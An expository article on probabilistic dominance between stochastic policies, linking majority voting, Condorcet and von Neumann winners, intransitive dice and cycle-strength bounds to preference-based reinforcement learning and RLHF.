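# Probabilistic dominance and Condorcet winners in learning from pairwise preferences

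## How comparing policies becomes an election

Probabilistic dominance is a rule for ranking policies, or ways of acting, whose results depend partly on chance. Policy A ranks above policy B if a run of A is more likely to turn out better than a run of B than to turn out worse. Applying the rule requires no scores, only someone who can tell which of two finished runs is better. The rule is majority voting with random runs in place of voters. Probability theorists call the same comparison stochastic precedence, and De Santis and Spizzichino (2020), in *Construction of aggregation paradoxes through load-sharing dependence models*, point out that it shares a well-known defect with majority voting, which is that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

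### Histories and policies

The setting is a decision process that unfolds in steps. Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, describes it with a finite set of states (the situations that can arise), a finite set of actions, and, for each action in each state, a probability for every state that may come next. For a delivery robot the state might be its position and battery charge, and the action "turn left", which usually works and sometimes ends against a wall. A history is the record of one complete run,

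$$h = (s_0, a_1, s_1, a_2, s_2, \dots, s_t),$$

with states $s$ and actions $a$ in alternation. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Because chance helps to determine the next state, the same policy produces different histories on different occasions, and all that a policy fixes is a probability distribution over histories. There are usually a great many policies. With ten states and four actions there are already $4^{10}$, a little over a million.

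Standard theory compares policies numerically. Each action in each state earns a reward, the value of a history is the sum of its rewards (later ones usually count for less), and the value of a policy is the average value of its histories. This works well when the rewards measure something real, but when they are arbitrary, the ranking of policies can depend on the numbers chosen. Suppose that histories come in three grades, good, middling and bad, and that one policy always yields a middling history while another yields a good or a bad one with equal chance. If bad scores 0 and good scores 1, the first policy has the higher average when middling scores above 0.5 and the lower average when it scores below 0.5. The order of the grades requires only that middling score between 0 and 1, so it doesn't determine which policy ranks higher.

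*Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier study in which researchers trained a program to choose doses in a simulated cancer treatment. To do so, they had to assign a number to a patient's death, and they chose −60. Their reward function needed four thresholds and eight scores in all, and they noted that these quantities strongly influenced the results. A doctor who could not justify −60 over −50 or −600 can still say that a treatment the patient survives is better than one the patient does not. Chess commentators similarly use standard symbols to rank "White has the upper hand" above "White is better", without attaching a percentage of games won to either.

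### The rule and its margin

With an order on histories but no scores, averages are out of reach. Weng gives the rule that most work on learning from such preferences used instead. Write $h_A$ for a random history from policy A and $\succsim$ for "at least as good as". Then

$$A \succsim B \iff P[h_A \succsim h_B] \;\ge\; P[h_B \succsim h_A].$$

On the right the symbol compares histories, which someone can judge directly; on the left it compares policies, which is what the rule defines.

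Histories of equal merit drop out of this comparison. Let $w$ be the probability that A's history is strictly better, $l$ the probability that B's is strictly better, and $t$ the probability that they are equally good. The left-hand probability is $w + t$ and the right-hand one is $l + t$, so the condition reduces to $w \ge l$. The difference is the margin,

$$m(A,B) = w - l,$$

which lies between −1 and 1 and changes sign when A and B change places. If A's history is better in 45% of cases, B's in 35%, and the remaining 20% are ties, then the two sides of the rule are 65% and 55%, and the margin is 0.10.

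Some papers, such as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), instead require a winning option to beat each rival with probability above 0.5. Without ties, this is equivalent to requiring a positive margin against each rival. With ties, the two conditions can differ. Policy A in the example has a positive margin over B but wins outright only 45% of the time. Counting a tie as half a win makes the conditions equivalent again, because A's share is then $(1+m)/2$ (55% here), which exceeds one half exactly when the margin $m$ is positive.

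The rule gives a tie between the steady policy and the risky one, because the risky policy's history is better half the time and worse half the time, whatever number is assigned to "middling". If the chance of a good history rose to 60%, the risky policy would win by 0.20. Weng mentions two circumstances in which a designer might want this rule even when scores are available. One is when someone will face the decision only a few times, so variability matters and averages convey little information about it. The other is a competition, where the aim is to finish ahead of the other side.

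### Winners and cycles

A strict Condorcet winner is an option with a positive margin over every other option. A weak Condorcet winner has no negative margin, so it may tie with some options but loses to none. Both are named after the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who studied pairwise majority voting in the late eighteenth century. There can be at most one strict winner, since two would each have to beat the other, but there can be several weak winners, all tied with one another.

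For policies, the weak definition of a Condorcet winner is usually more suitable. Two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches have the same distribution over histories, so in independent runs neither is more likely to beat the other. Neither can then be a strict winner, however well both perform against all other policies. Weng calls a policy that is optimal under the rule a "Condorcet winner". This is a winner in the weak sense, because the rule requires only that the policy be "at least as good" as every other.

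Neither kind need exist. The standard textbook example takes three voters and three candidates:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Suppose voter 1 ranks three candidates X, Y, Z from best to worst, voter 2 ranks them Y, Z, X, and voter 3 ranks them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent, so whichever candidate wins, a majority would have preferred a particular other one.

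### One draw, one voter

We fix a list of K policies, run each once, independently of the others, and rank the resulting K histories from best to worst, allowing ties. Replacing each history with the policy that produced it gives a ballot in which one "voter" ranks K "candidates". Running the same K policies again gives another voter's ballot. The electorate is the set of all possible draws of K histories, each draw weighted by its probability.

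The share of this electorate that ranks A level with or above B is the probability that A's history is at least as good as B's, which is $P[h_A \succsim h_B]$ in Weng's rule. The other K − 2 histories on the ballot do not affect this share, because which of two histories is better does not depend on what else was drawn. The rule therefore ranks A above B by simple majority, exactly when more voters rank A above B than B above A. A policy that loses to no rival under the rule is a weak Condorcet winner of this election.

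We can estimate the margin between two policies without listing every ballot, by running both many times and counting how often each one wins, much as a pollster questions a sample of voters. With a thousand independent pairs of runs, the standard error of the estimated margin is at most about 0.03. The number of candidates is a harder problem, because a million policies make about 500 billion pairs.

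*Existence and construction of voting situations concordant with ranking patterns* (De Santis and Spizzichino, 2022) gives a formal version of the correspondence. Suppose each of n voters has a complete and transitive ranking of the candidates, with no ties. Pick one voter at random and let $X_i$ be the position of candidate i in that voter's ranking, with 1 the best. Then, for any group of candidates, the probability that $X_i$ is the smallest in the group equals the fraction of voters who would vote for i if only that group stood for election. Conversely, any set of random quantities that never tie gives a probability to each possible ordering. If these probabilities are rational, multiplying them by a common denominator gives the number of voters with each ranking in a matching election.

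An example from their 2020 paper makes a convenient check. It assigns these probabilities, in eighteenths, to the six orderings of three candidates:

| Ordering, best first | Eighteenths, or ballots out of 18 |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Candidate 3 ranks above candidate 1 on 10 of the 18 ballots and above candidate 2 on 12, so it is the strict Condorcet winner. Candidates 1 and 2 tie, each ranking above the other on nine ballots. Dividing these counts by 18 gives probabilities of 5/9, 2/3 and 1/2, which lead to the same conclusion.

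De Santis and Spizzichino go on to prove that every conceivable pattern of election results, over all subsets of the candidates at once, arises from some electorate and hence from some set of random quantities. For example, a candidate can beat each rival head to head and still finish last in every contest among three or more in which voters name only their favourite. Similarly, because probabilistic dominance compares policies only in pairs, the Condorcet winner can be the policy least likely to produce the best history of all, and with many policies its chance of doing so can be close to zero.

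All this assumes that any two histories can be compared, which is often untrue. Weng considers a navigation problem in which each trip has a duration, a cost and a length. One trip is better than another only if it is at least as good on every count and better on at least one (economists call this Pareto dominance). Suppose, ignoring length, that one trip takes an hour and costs €20, while another takes three hours and costs €10. Neither is better, but they are not equally good either. The rule can still be applied, because an incomparable pair adds nothing to either side of the inequality. A tie adds the same amount to both sides, so the margin is $w - l$ in both cases. The rule therefore treats incomparable histories the same as equivalent ones, which Weng notes but regards as a minor issue.

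This is minor when such pairs are rare, but the ballots are no longer rankings. Suppose there is also a two-hour trip for €30. It is plainly worse than the one-hour trip, and the three-hour trip is incomparable with both. If "incomparable" meant "tied", the one-hour and two-hour trips would each be tied with the three-hour trip and therefore with each other, which they are not. Theorems about voters with complete, transitive rankings, including the one just described, therefore do not directly apply to such voters. The majority can also be very small. If 97% of the pairs are incomparable, with A better in 2% and B in 1%, then A wins even though only three voters in a hundred have a preference between them.

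### Shared luck and separate luck

The K histories on a ballot come from independent runs, and the result can depend on this. Suppose that three policies A, B and C each produce a number, higher being better, and that a single roll with three equally likely results determines all three numbers at once:

| Shared roll | A | B | C | Ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | C, B, A |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | B, A, C |
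| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | A, C, B |

B beats A on rolls 1 and 2, A beats C on rolls 2 and 3, and C beats B on rolls 1 and 3. The winner of each pair wins in two thirds of cases, a margin of 1/3. Each of the three loses to one of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner. The right-hand column is the three-voter table with the letters changed.

If each policy instead gets its own roll, there are 27 equally likely combinations. A's number is higher than B's in nine of them, lower in nine and equal in nine, and the same holds for the other two pairs. Every margin is therefore zero, and all three policies are weak Condorcet winners. This is as it should be, since each policy yields 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The cycle came entirely from how the shared roll lined up their results. With enough faces on the shared die, the probability that one policy beats another can be as close to 1 as one likes,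 even when their distributions are identical. For example, if the die has a hundred faces and the second policy's number is always one higher than the first's, except that it is 1 when the first's is 100, the second policy wins 99 times in 100.

Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe PEGASUS, a method that Ng and Jordan introduced in 2000. It tests different policies from the same random starting states and with the same sequences of random numbers, which sharply reduces sampling noise. Sharing random numbers doesn't change the expected difference between two policies' results, because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages however the two quantities depend on each other. But it does change probabilistic dominance itself, as well as the noise in the estimate, so a programmer who used shared random numbers to estimate dominance could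 report a clear winner among policies that are in fact the same.

Weng's formula does not specify how the two histories are related. Independence is the natural reading, since a policy fixes only the distribution of its own histories, and a ranking of policies should not depend on how a simulator is set up. Shared chance events are appropriate for some questions, such as which of two traders will finish ahead in the same market on the same day, but the answer then concerns the two policies together with that market. Independence removes the cycles caused by correlation between the histories, but others remain possible, as three suitably numbered dice show. These cycles can also arise with a single judge whose ranking of histories is flawless, for the same reason as in the three-voter table.

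### Where the rule comes from, and what to do about cycles

Buffet and colleagues call the rule a popular decision model and credit it to two 2012 papers, one by Yue and co-authors and the other by Fürnkranz and colleagues. Fürnkranz and colleagues did set up the problem in the form that later work adopted, ranking policies from preferences over whole histories, but their formal framework ranks policies by a stricter relation, stochastic dominance. When all histories can be ranked, A stochastically dominates B if, for every level of quality, A is at least as likely as B to reach that level or better. They use Massey's generalisation of this relation to histories that are only partly ordered. They do count wins between pairs of histories in their cancer experiment, but there they use the counts in a statistical test to choose between two actions in a given state.

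Stochastic dominance, the stricter relation, can never produce a cycle, but it often leaves two policies unranked. It doesn't rank the steady policy against the risky one, because the risky policy is more likely to reach "good" and the steady one is more likely to reach "middling or better". When histories are fully ranked and A stochastically dominates B, probabilistic dominance with independent runs never ranks B above A. Whatever history B produces, A is at least as likely to match or better it as a second, independent run of B would be, and two independent runs of B are equally likely to beat each other. Probabilistic dominance also compares the pairs that stochastic dominance leaves unranked, and these added comparisons can create cycles.

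Weng sorts the ways of dealing with cycles into three. One is to assume conditions under which they cannot occur. The early work on duelling bandits did this, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which of them wins. The most common such assumption today is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every option $y$ a hidden reward $r(y)$ and sets

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(y') - r(y)}}.$$

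An option with one more unit of reward than its opponent wins about 73% of the time. The probability that $y$ beats $y'$ exceeds one half exactly when $r(y)$ exceeds $r(y')$, so the majority order matches the order of the rewards and cannot contain a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the option with the highest reward is a Condorcet winner and also beats any given opponent more often than any other option would.

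However, the model has to hold for the policies being compared. A model that describes a judge's choices between histories may not describe comparisons between policies, because one policy's probability of beating another is an average over many pairs of histories. When the reward gaps between histories are large, the judge's choices become almost certain, and any cycle among policies that could occur with a flawless judge can occur again.

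Ruling out cycles may not be enough to guarantee an optimal policy. According to *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023), some environments have no optimal policy even when the ranking of all distributions over histories is complete and transitive. The paper addresses this by adding a condition called consistency. Such a ranking of a finite list of policies, made once from the start of the run, always has a top. So the result matters where the list is infinite, or where an optimal policy must do more than come top of one list.

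Another response is to keep the pairwise results and apply a different voting rule to them, such as choosing the option with the highest Copeland score (the number of rivals it beats) or the highest Borda score (its average probability of beating a rival). *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) argues that when a Condorcet winner exists, there is good reason to insist on choosing it. The Copeland rule always does so, but the Borda rule may not. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, with an average of 60%. B gets 40% against A but 100% against C, so the Borda rule chooses B, with an average of 70%.

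The last response is to allow lotteries, or mixed policies, which pick one policy at random at the start of a run and follow it to the end. Weng distinguishes these from randomised policies, which draw a fresh action at random in each state. In the shared-roll example, a lottery that gives A, B and C a third each breaks even against each of them. Against A, it ties when it has picked A, gains 1/3 when it has picked B and loses 1/3 when it has picked C. For any finite list of policies, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some lottery at least breaks even against every rival.

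## Three dice that beat one another in a circle

Three dice can produce a cycle even when every run is independent. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities* (Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2016) uses the following set in a game where two players each choose a die and throw it, and the higher number wins.

| Die | Faces | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3.5 |
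| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6 | 3.5 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 | 3.5 |

No number appears on two dice, so two different dice never tie, and each pair of throws has 36 equally likely results. A beats B when A shows 4 and B shows 3, which happens in 5 × 5 = 25 results. B wins the other 11, so A's margin over B is 14/36. B beats C in the 6 results where B shows 6 and the 15 where B shows 3 and C shows 2, for 21 wins, 15 losses and a margin of 6/36. C beats A in the 18 results where C shows 5 and the 3 where C shows 2 and A shows 1, so its margin is also 6/36. Each die loses to one of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner, strict or weak.

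Expected value doesn't distinguish the dice, because all three average 3.5. Variance doesn't help much either, since A and B both have a variance of 1.25 and A still beats B 25 times in 36. *Nontransitivity in Trybula triplets* (Yakusheva, 2026) studies a family of three random quantities that form a cycle even though all three have the same mean and variance. The Polish mathematician Stanisław Trybuła first proposed this family.

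The averages are equal only because of the particular numbers painted on the faces. Which die wins depends only on the order of those numbers. If 60 replaces the 6, B has the highest average, 12.5. If 50 also replaces the 5, C has the highest, 26. If instead 100, 101 and 102 replace the 4, 5 and 6, A has the highest. These changes leave every margin the same, so a designer who had to assign scores to the six results could give any of the three dice the highest average.

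Gilbert and colleagues also turn the game into a small decision process. The player first decides whether to throw A and, if not, chooses between B and C. One possible history is "start, not A, second choice, throw C, 5". There are four policies, but the two that throw A differ only in a choice they never reach, so comparing the policies is the same as comparing the three dice.

### A lottery that no die beats

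Suppose a lottery picks A, B and C with chances $a$, $b$ and $c$. Its margin against a particular die is the average of the three dice's margins against that die, weighted by these chances. In units of 1/36, the margins are

$$\text{against A: } 6c - 14b, \qquad \text{against B: } 14a - 6c, \qquad \text{against C: } 6b - 6a.$$

All three are zero when $a = b$ and $7a = 3c$. Since the chances add up to 1, A and B each get 3/13 and C gets 7/13, which is the solution that Gilbert and colleagues state. Against A, for instance, the lottery gains 6 × 7/13 = 42/13 from picking C and loses 14 × 3/13 = 42/13 from picking B.

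C gets more than half the weight, even though it beats A only narrowly, because A beats B by so much. A lottery that includes B loses to A unless it also includes enough C, the only die that beats A. An even split, which worked for the symmetrical cycle in the shared-roll example, has too little C here and loses to A by 2/27. For any cycle of three in which A beats B by $u$, B beats C by $v$ and C beats A by $w$, the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio $v : w : u$, so each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two.

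The solution is unique. The three margins above, multiplied by 6, 6 and 14 respectively, sum to zero for all values of $a$, $b$ and $c$, so a lottery that gains against one die must lose to another. A lottery that loses to none must therefore tie with all three, and the equations for these ties have only one solution.

The lottery gives the same distribution of numbers as a 26-sided die with one 1, seven 2s, five 3s, five 4s, seven 5s and one 6. Gilbert and colleagues point out that a player can also get this distribution by throwing A with probability 3/13 at the first choice and, after declining A, throwing B with probability 3/10 or C with probability 7/10. This is a randomised policy rather than a mixed one, but in this game the two are equally good. No policy with a fixed action for each state is as good, because it amounts to throwing a single die, which one of the other dice beats.

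### Why such a lottery always exists

The dice are a special case of a general fact. Take any finite list of options and write $m_{ij}$ for the margin of option $i$ over option $j$. If $p$ and $q$ are lotteries over the list, with independent draws, the margin of $p$ over $q$ is

$$m(p,q) = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, q_j\, m_{ij}.$$

Now imagine a game in which one player chooses $p$, another chooses $q$, and the second pays the first $m(p,q)$. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, because $m(p,q) = -m(q,p)$, and it follows that $m(p,p) = 0$: a lottery ties with a second, independent draw from itself. Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers all zero-sum games with finitely many options, and gives

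$$\max_p \min_q m(p,q) \;=\; \min_q \max_p m(p,q) \;=\; v.$$

The left-hand expression is the most that the first player can secure against an opponent who knows $p$ before replying. The common value $v$ can't be positive, because the opponent could copy $p$ and tie. If $v$ were negative, then by the right-hand expression there would be a lottery $q$ with $m(p,q) < 0$ for every $p$, including $p = q$, which contradicts $m(q,q) = 0$. So $v = 0$, and a lottery $p$ that attains the maximum on the left has $m(p,q) \ge 0$ against every $q$, which means that no single option or other lottery beats it.

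The proof holds wherever the margins come from, whether dice, voters, or a single judge whose preferences between histories are circular. The list must be finite, however, and the theorem gives no practical way to find the lottery when the list contains every policy of a large decision process.

This lottery has different names in different fields. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) use the voting theory term "maximal lottery" and credit the idea to Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984). They add that Fishburn had already noted that its existence follows from the minimax theorem. Gilbert and colleagues call it a "von Neumann solution", a name they take from 2015 work on duelling bandits by Dudík and co-authors, who use "von Neumann winner" with the same meaning. It is also called a "Nash policy" because a pair of such lotteries, one for each player, is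 a Nash equilibrium of the game.

If a strict Condorcet winner exists, it is the only von Neumann winner, because any lottery that gives some chance to another option loses to it. A von Neumann winner can therefore mix options only when there is no strict Condorcet winner. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong give an example with five voters in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*. Two voters rank the options a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, a, b. Option a beats b by one vote, b beats c by three, and c beats a by one. The ratio $v : w : u$ is 3 : 1 : 1, so the lottery picks a with probability 3/5.

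In the same example, a voter can benefit from misreporting their preferences. If one of the two voters who prefer b, c, a reports c, a, b instead, the ratio becomes 1 : 1 : 3, which moves two fifths of the probability from a to c. The voter benefits because their true ranking puts a last. Brandt and colleagues prove that when voters compare lotteries by probabilistic dominance, no rule that always elects a strict Condorcet winner is safe from such misreporting if there are at least four options and an odd number of voters, five or more.

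A von Neumann winner wins only in the weak sense that it loses to no option. Its margins against the options it includes, weighted by their probabilities, average to $m(p,p) = 0$. None of these margins is negative, so each must be zero. The lottery therefore ties with every option it includes and can beat only options it leaves out. The lottery over the dice includes all three, so it beats none of them.

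In an example from Brandl and Brandt, a hundred delegates vote on four ways of dividing a national budget. The first proposal beats the second by 40 votes, the second beats the third by 10, and the third beats the first by 10. The fourth loses to the first and third by 80 votes each but beats the second by 10. The winning lottery gives chances of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 to the first three proposals and none to the fourth. It ties with each of the first three and beats the fourth by an average of 65 votes. Since money is divisible, the delegates can blend the three budgets in the same proportions instead of drawing lots.

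People often object that circular preferences are irrational because they can be exploited. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up with the original die and less money. Brandl and Brandt reply that this works only if the person is never allowed to consider all the options together. Someone free to choose any lottery over the dice takes the best one, and no later offer improves on it. This reply holds only until the draw. If the lottery produces C, its holder would again prefer B, so the person is protected only if they keep the die they drew.

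Brandl and Brandt also argue for comparing lotteries by their margins. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a voting rule ranks three or more options transitively, never goes against a unanimous preference, and ranks any two options without regard to the others, then one voter dictates the outcome. Brandl and Brandt let the outcomes be lotteries and drop the requirement that the collective preference be transitive. With at least five options and under some regularity conditions, exactly one rule that treats voters equally then meets Arrow's other conditions. It adds up the votes for and against each option in each pair and places lottery $p$ above lottery $q$ when the margin of $p$ over $q$ is positive. The rule requires each voter to compare lotteries by probabilistic dominance, and Brandl and Brandt cite an extensive experiment by Butler and Pogrebna (2018) that found significant evidence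 that people do so.

### Three grades of history rule out a cycle

The dice have six different results between them, and with fewer, a cycle may be impossible. Suppose histories come in three grades (good, middling and bad), histories of the same grade tie, and runs are independent. Let $g_A$ be the chance that policy A yields a good history and $b_A$ the chance that it yields a bad one.

A's history is better than B's in three pairings of grades: good against middling, good against bad, and middling against bad. Add the pairing in which both are middling. The four together are exactly the cases in which A avoids a bad history and B misses a good one. Independence lets the two probabilities multiply, so

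$$P(\text{A's is better}) + P(\text{both middling}) = (1 - b_A)(1 - g_B).$$

The same holds with A and B exchanged. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the middling pairs and leaves the margin:

$$m(A,B) = (1 - b_A)(1 - g_B) - (1 - b_B)(1 - g_A).$$

Unless one of the policies is certain to yield a good history, A beats B exactly when

$$\frac{1 - b_A}{1 - g_A} > \frac{1 - b_B}{1 - g_B}.$$

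Every policy now has a number of its own, its chance of avoiding a bad history divided by its chance of missing a good one. The policy with the larger number wins, and numbers can't go round in a circle. To include policies that are certain to yield a good history, for which the ratio $R$ is infinite, replace $R$ by $(R-1)/(R+1)$, which keeps the order and works out as

$$\frac{P(\text{good}) - P(\text{bad})}{1 + P(\text{middling})}.$$

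This score runs from −1 for a policy that always ends badly to 1 for one that always ends well. A policy that always yields a middling history and one that yields good and bad ones with equal probability both score 0, which is why they tied in the earlier comparison.

Brandl and Brandt give the ratio in a footnote, as a utility divided by a weight. They also find that the comparison of lotteries is transitive for every ranking with at most three grades, but can be intransitive with four. With three grades and a finite list of policies, the policy with the highest score is therefore at least a weak Condorcet winner, and no lottery beats it either. This holds even if there are millions of different histories, as long as the judge sorts them into at most three grades.

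The runs must be independent. The shared-roll example produced a cycle with only three results because its probabilities did not multiply.

### Four grades allow one

Number the grades from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) and take three policies:

| Policy | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

X beats Y whenever X reaches grade 3, so its margin is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. Y beats Z whenever Z falls to grade 1, also by a margin of 0.10. Z beats X whenever Z reaches grade 4, which has probability 0.45. Z loses to X when Z falls to grade 1 and X reaches grade 3, which has probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, and otherwise they tie at grade 1. Z's margin over X is therefore 0.1475, which completes the cycle. By the rule for the weights, the von Neumann winner assigns probabilities 40/139, 59/139 and 40/139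 to X, Y and Z, or about 29%, 42% and 29%.

Brandl and Brandt use the same construction with 0.4 and 0.6 in place of 0.45 and 0.55. Their margins are 1/5, 1/5 and 1/25, so Z and X are nearly tied. In general, if $s$ is the larger of the two chances, the margins are $2s - 1$, $2s - 1$ and $1 - s - s^2$. All three are positive when $s$ lies between 0.5 and $(\sqrt5 - 1)/2$, about 0.618.

Z wins outright against X only 45% of the time, so the dice form no cycle under the stricter requirement of winning more than half of all comparisons. *Local fluctuations, majorization, and nontransitivity in cube tilings of Z^d* (2026) makes the same distinction in a geometric setting, where the scores are counts of black cubes in a randomly shifted window. In three dimensions, the winning chances round the cycle are 27/64, 28/64 and 29/64, each larger than the chance of losing but below one half. A separate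 construction in four dimensions gives 132/256, 131/256 and 129/256, all just above one half.

Splitting grade 1 into two grades, for five in all, removes the ties from the four-grade example by making Z's low result slightly better than X's. X still beats Y with chance $s$, and Y still beats Z with chance $s$, but Z now beats X with chance $1 - s^2$. All three chances are equal when $s \approx 0.618$, and no cycle of three independent random quantities can have all three chances higher than this.

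### How strong a cycle can be

Hugo Steinhaus and Trybuła started the subject with a short note in 1959. According to *Intransitive Dice* (2013), the note showed only that three independent random quantities can each beat the next with probability above one half, and didn't mention dice. Martin Gardner introduced dice to the subject in his 1970 *Mathematical Games* column, which described a set of four invented by the statistician Bradley Efron.

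A natural measure of a cycle's strength is the smallest winning probability in it. Usiskin (1964), in *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox*, asked how large this probability can be. For $n$ quantities that may depend on each other, the maximum is $(n-1)/n$. At most $n - 1$ of the $n$ comparisons in a cycle can hold on any one occasion, because if all of them held, a number would be larger than itself. The probabilities therefore add up to at most $n - 1$, so the smallest is at most $(n-1)/n$. For three options this bound is 2/3, and an electorate of three equal blocs with rotated rankings attains it.

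Independence lowers the limit. Usiskin found 0.618 for three quantities and 2/3 for four, and a limit of 3/4 as the number grows. He wrote that nobody seemed to have considered the question, but Rooney (2025), in *Winning Probabilities of Balanced and Nontransitive n-tuples of Dice*, traces the bound for three to Trybuła (1961), in *On the paradox of three random variables*. For general $n$ the bound is

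$$\pi_n = 1 - \frac{1}{4\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{n+2}\right)},$$

and Rooney credits this closed form to Bogdanov in 2010, with a separate geometric proof by Komisarski in 2021.

| Options in the cycle | Largest weakest link, dependent | Largest weakest link, independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.732 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.750 |

For three options there is a sharper statement, which Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020), in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*, attribute to Trybuła and, independently, to Suck. Let $x$ be the smallest winning probability in a cycle and $y$ and $z$ the other two, all above one half and with no ties. Such a cycle exists exactly when

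$$x + yz \le 1.$$

The inequality is easy to see when one of the three quantities is a constant, like Y in the graded example. If X lands above the constant and Z below it, then X beats Z. Because X and Z are independent, the probability of this is the product of two of the winning chances, so Z beats X with probability at most one minus that product. The theorem extends this limit to every case. Since $y$ and $z$ are at least $x$, we get $x + x^2 \le 1$, so $x$ is at most 0.618.

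It also follows that one of the three probabilities can come close to 1, but only if the other two come close to one half. The dice of Gilbert and colleagues, with winning chances of 7/12, 7/12 and 25/36, give $x + yz = 427/432$, just below the upper limit of 1.

Efron's dice attain the bound for four:

| Die | Faces | Average |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2.67 |
| F | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3 |
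| G | 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 | 3.33 |
| H | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |

Among Efron's four dice, F beats E, G beats F, H beats G and E beats H, each with probability 2/3. E beats H even though it has the lowest average of the four. Brandt and colleagues note that the von Neumann winner is almost always unique, but these dice have more than one. A coin toss between F and H breaks even against all four dice, and so does a lottery that picks E or G with chance 3/7 each and H with chance 1/7.

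Three ordinary dice can come arbitrarily close to the bound but never reach it, because the bound, about 0.618, is irrational and dice with equally likely faces give only rational probabilities. Rooney proves that for three or more dice, every fraction above one half and up to the bound is achievable: some set of dice forms a cycle in which each die beats the next with exactly that probability. A research group had already settled the case of three dice in 2024, refuting a conjecture that the limit was 11/18, or about 0.611.

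The bounds also apply to policies if the judge ranks histories consistently and the runs are independent. Ties don't affect the bounds if each counts as half a win, because this gives the same win probabilities as breaking ties independently at random. Under these conditions, if one policy in every pair wins at least 75% of the time, no cycle of any length is possible. If the win rates are between 50% and 75%, whether there is a cycle depends on the policies. The bounds don't apply if the judge's preferences between histories are circular. For example, if three policies always produce rock, paper and scissors respectively, each policy beats one of the others every time.

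Independence rules out about nine in ten of the cycles that randomly chosen winning probabilities would form. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand choose three winning probabilities uniformly at random between 0 and 1. In an eighth of cases, all three exceed one half and so form a cycle, but only about 1.1% of all triples are cycles that independent quantities without ties can produce. These figures don't measure how often cycles occur among real policies, which depends on the policies compared.

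## A policy that wins more often but earns less on average

A policy can earn more on average and still lose most of its comparisons. Suppose a safe policy always earns 1, while a risky one earns 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The risky policy averages 4 but earns less than the safe one in 60% of runs. Its margin is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the safe policy is the Condorcet winner. Unlike the three dice, which all had the same average, these policies differ in expected reward, and the one with the lower average wins under majority rule.

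Both rules are cases of a single formula, as Gilbert and colleagues point out. Let $\varphi(x,y)$ be the advantage of history $x$ over history $y$, with $\varphi(y,x) = -\varphi(x,y)$, and rank A above B when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(h_A, h_B)\big] > 0$$

for independent runs. If $\varphi$ is the difference between the two rewards, this expectation is the difference between the two averages. If $\varphi$ is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, it is the margin. Decision theorists call $\varphi$ a skew-symmetric bilinear utility, a notion that Peter Fishburn introduced in 1982. The two rules differ only in how much a large win counts. The risky policy wins by 9 with probability 0.4 and loses by 1 with probability 0.6, so it comes out ahead by 3.6 − 0.6 = 3 when size counts and behind by 0.2 when it doesn't.

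### Comparing batches of runs

Now let the judge see two runs of each policy and say which pair has the higher average. The safe pair averages 1. The risky pair averages 0 if both runs fail, which has probability 0.6² = 0.36, and otherwise averages at least 5. The risky policy therefore wins 64% of these comparisons, and larger batches help it further:

| Runs per batch | Risky policy wins |
|---|---|
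| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 9 | 99% |

The expected difference between the two averages is 3 at every batch size. The spread around it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of runs in a batch, so the averages come out in the wrong order less often as $M$ grows.

Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) built a learning method on this effect in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a program on people's comparisons of its behaviour. Most such systems first fit a reward model to the comparisons and then look for a policy that scores well on the model. The reward model can overfit the comparisons, and its scores can be wrong for behaviour unlike anything in them. Zhang and colleagues use no reward model. Their judge sees two batches of runs and reports only which has the higher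 average reward, and they assume that the judge is always right.

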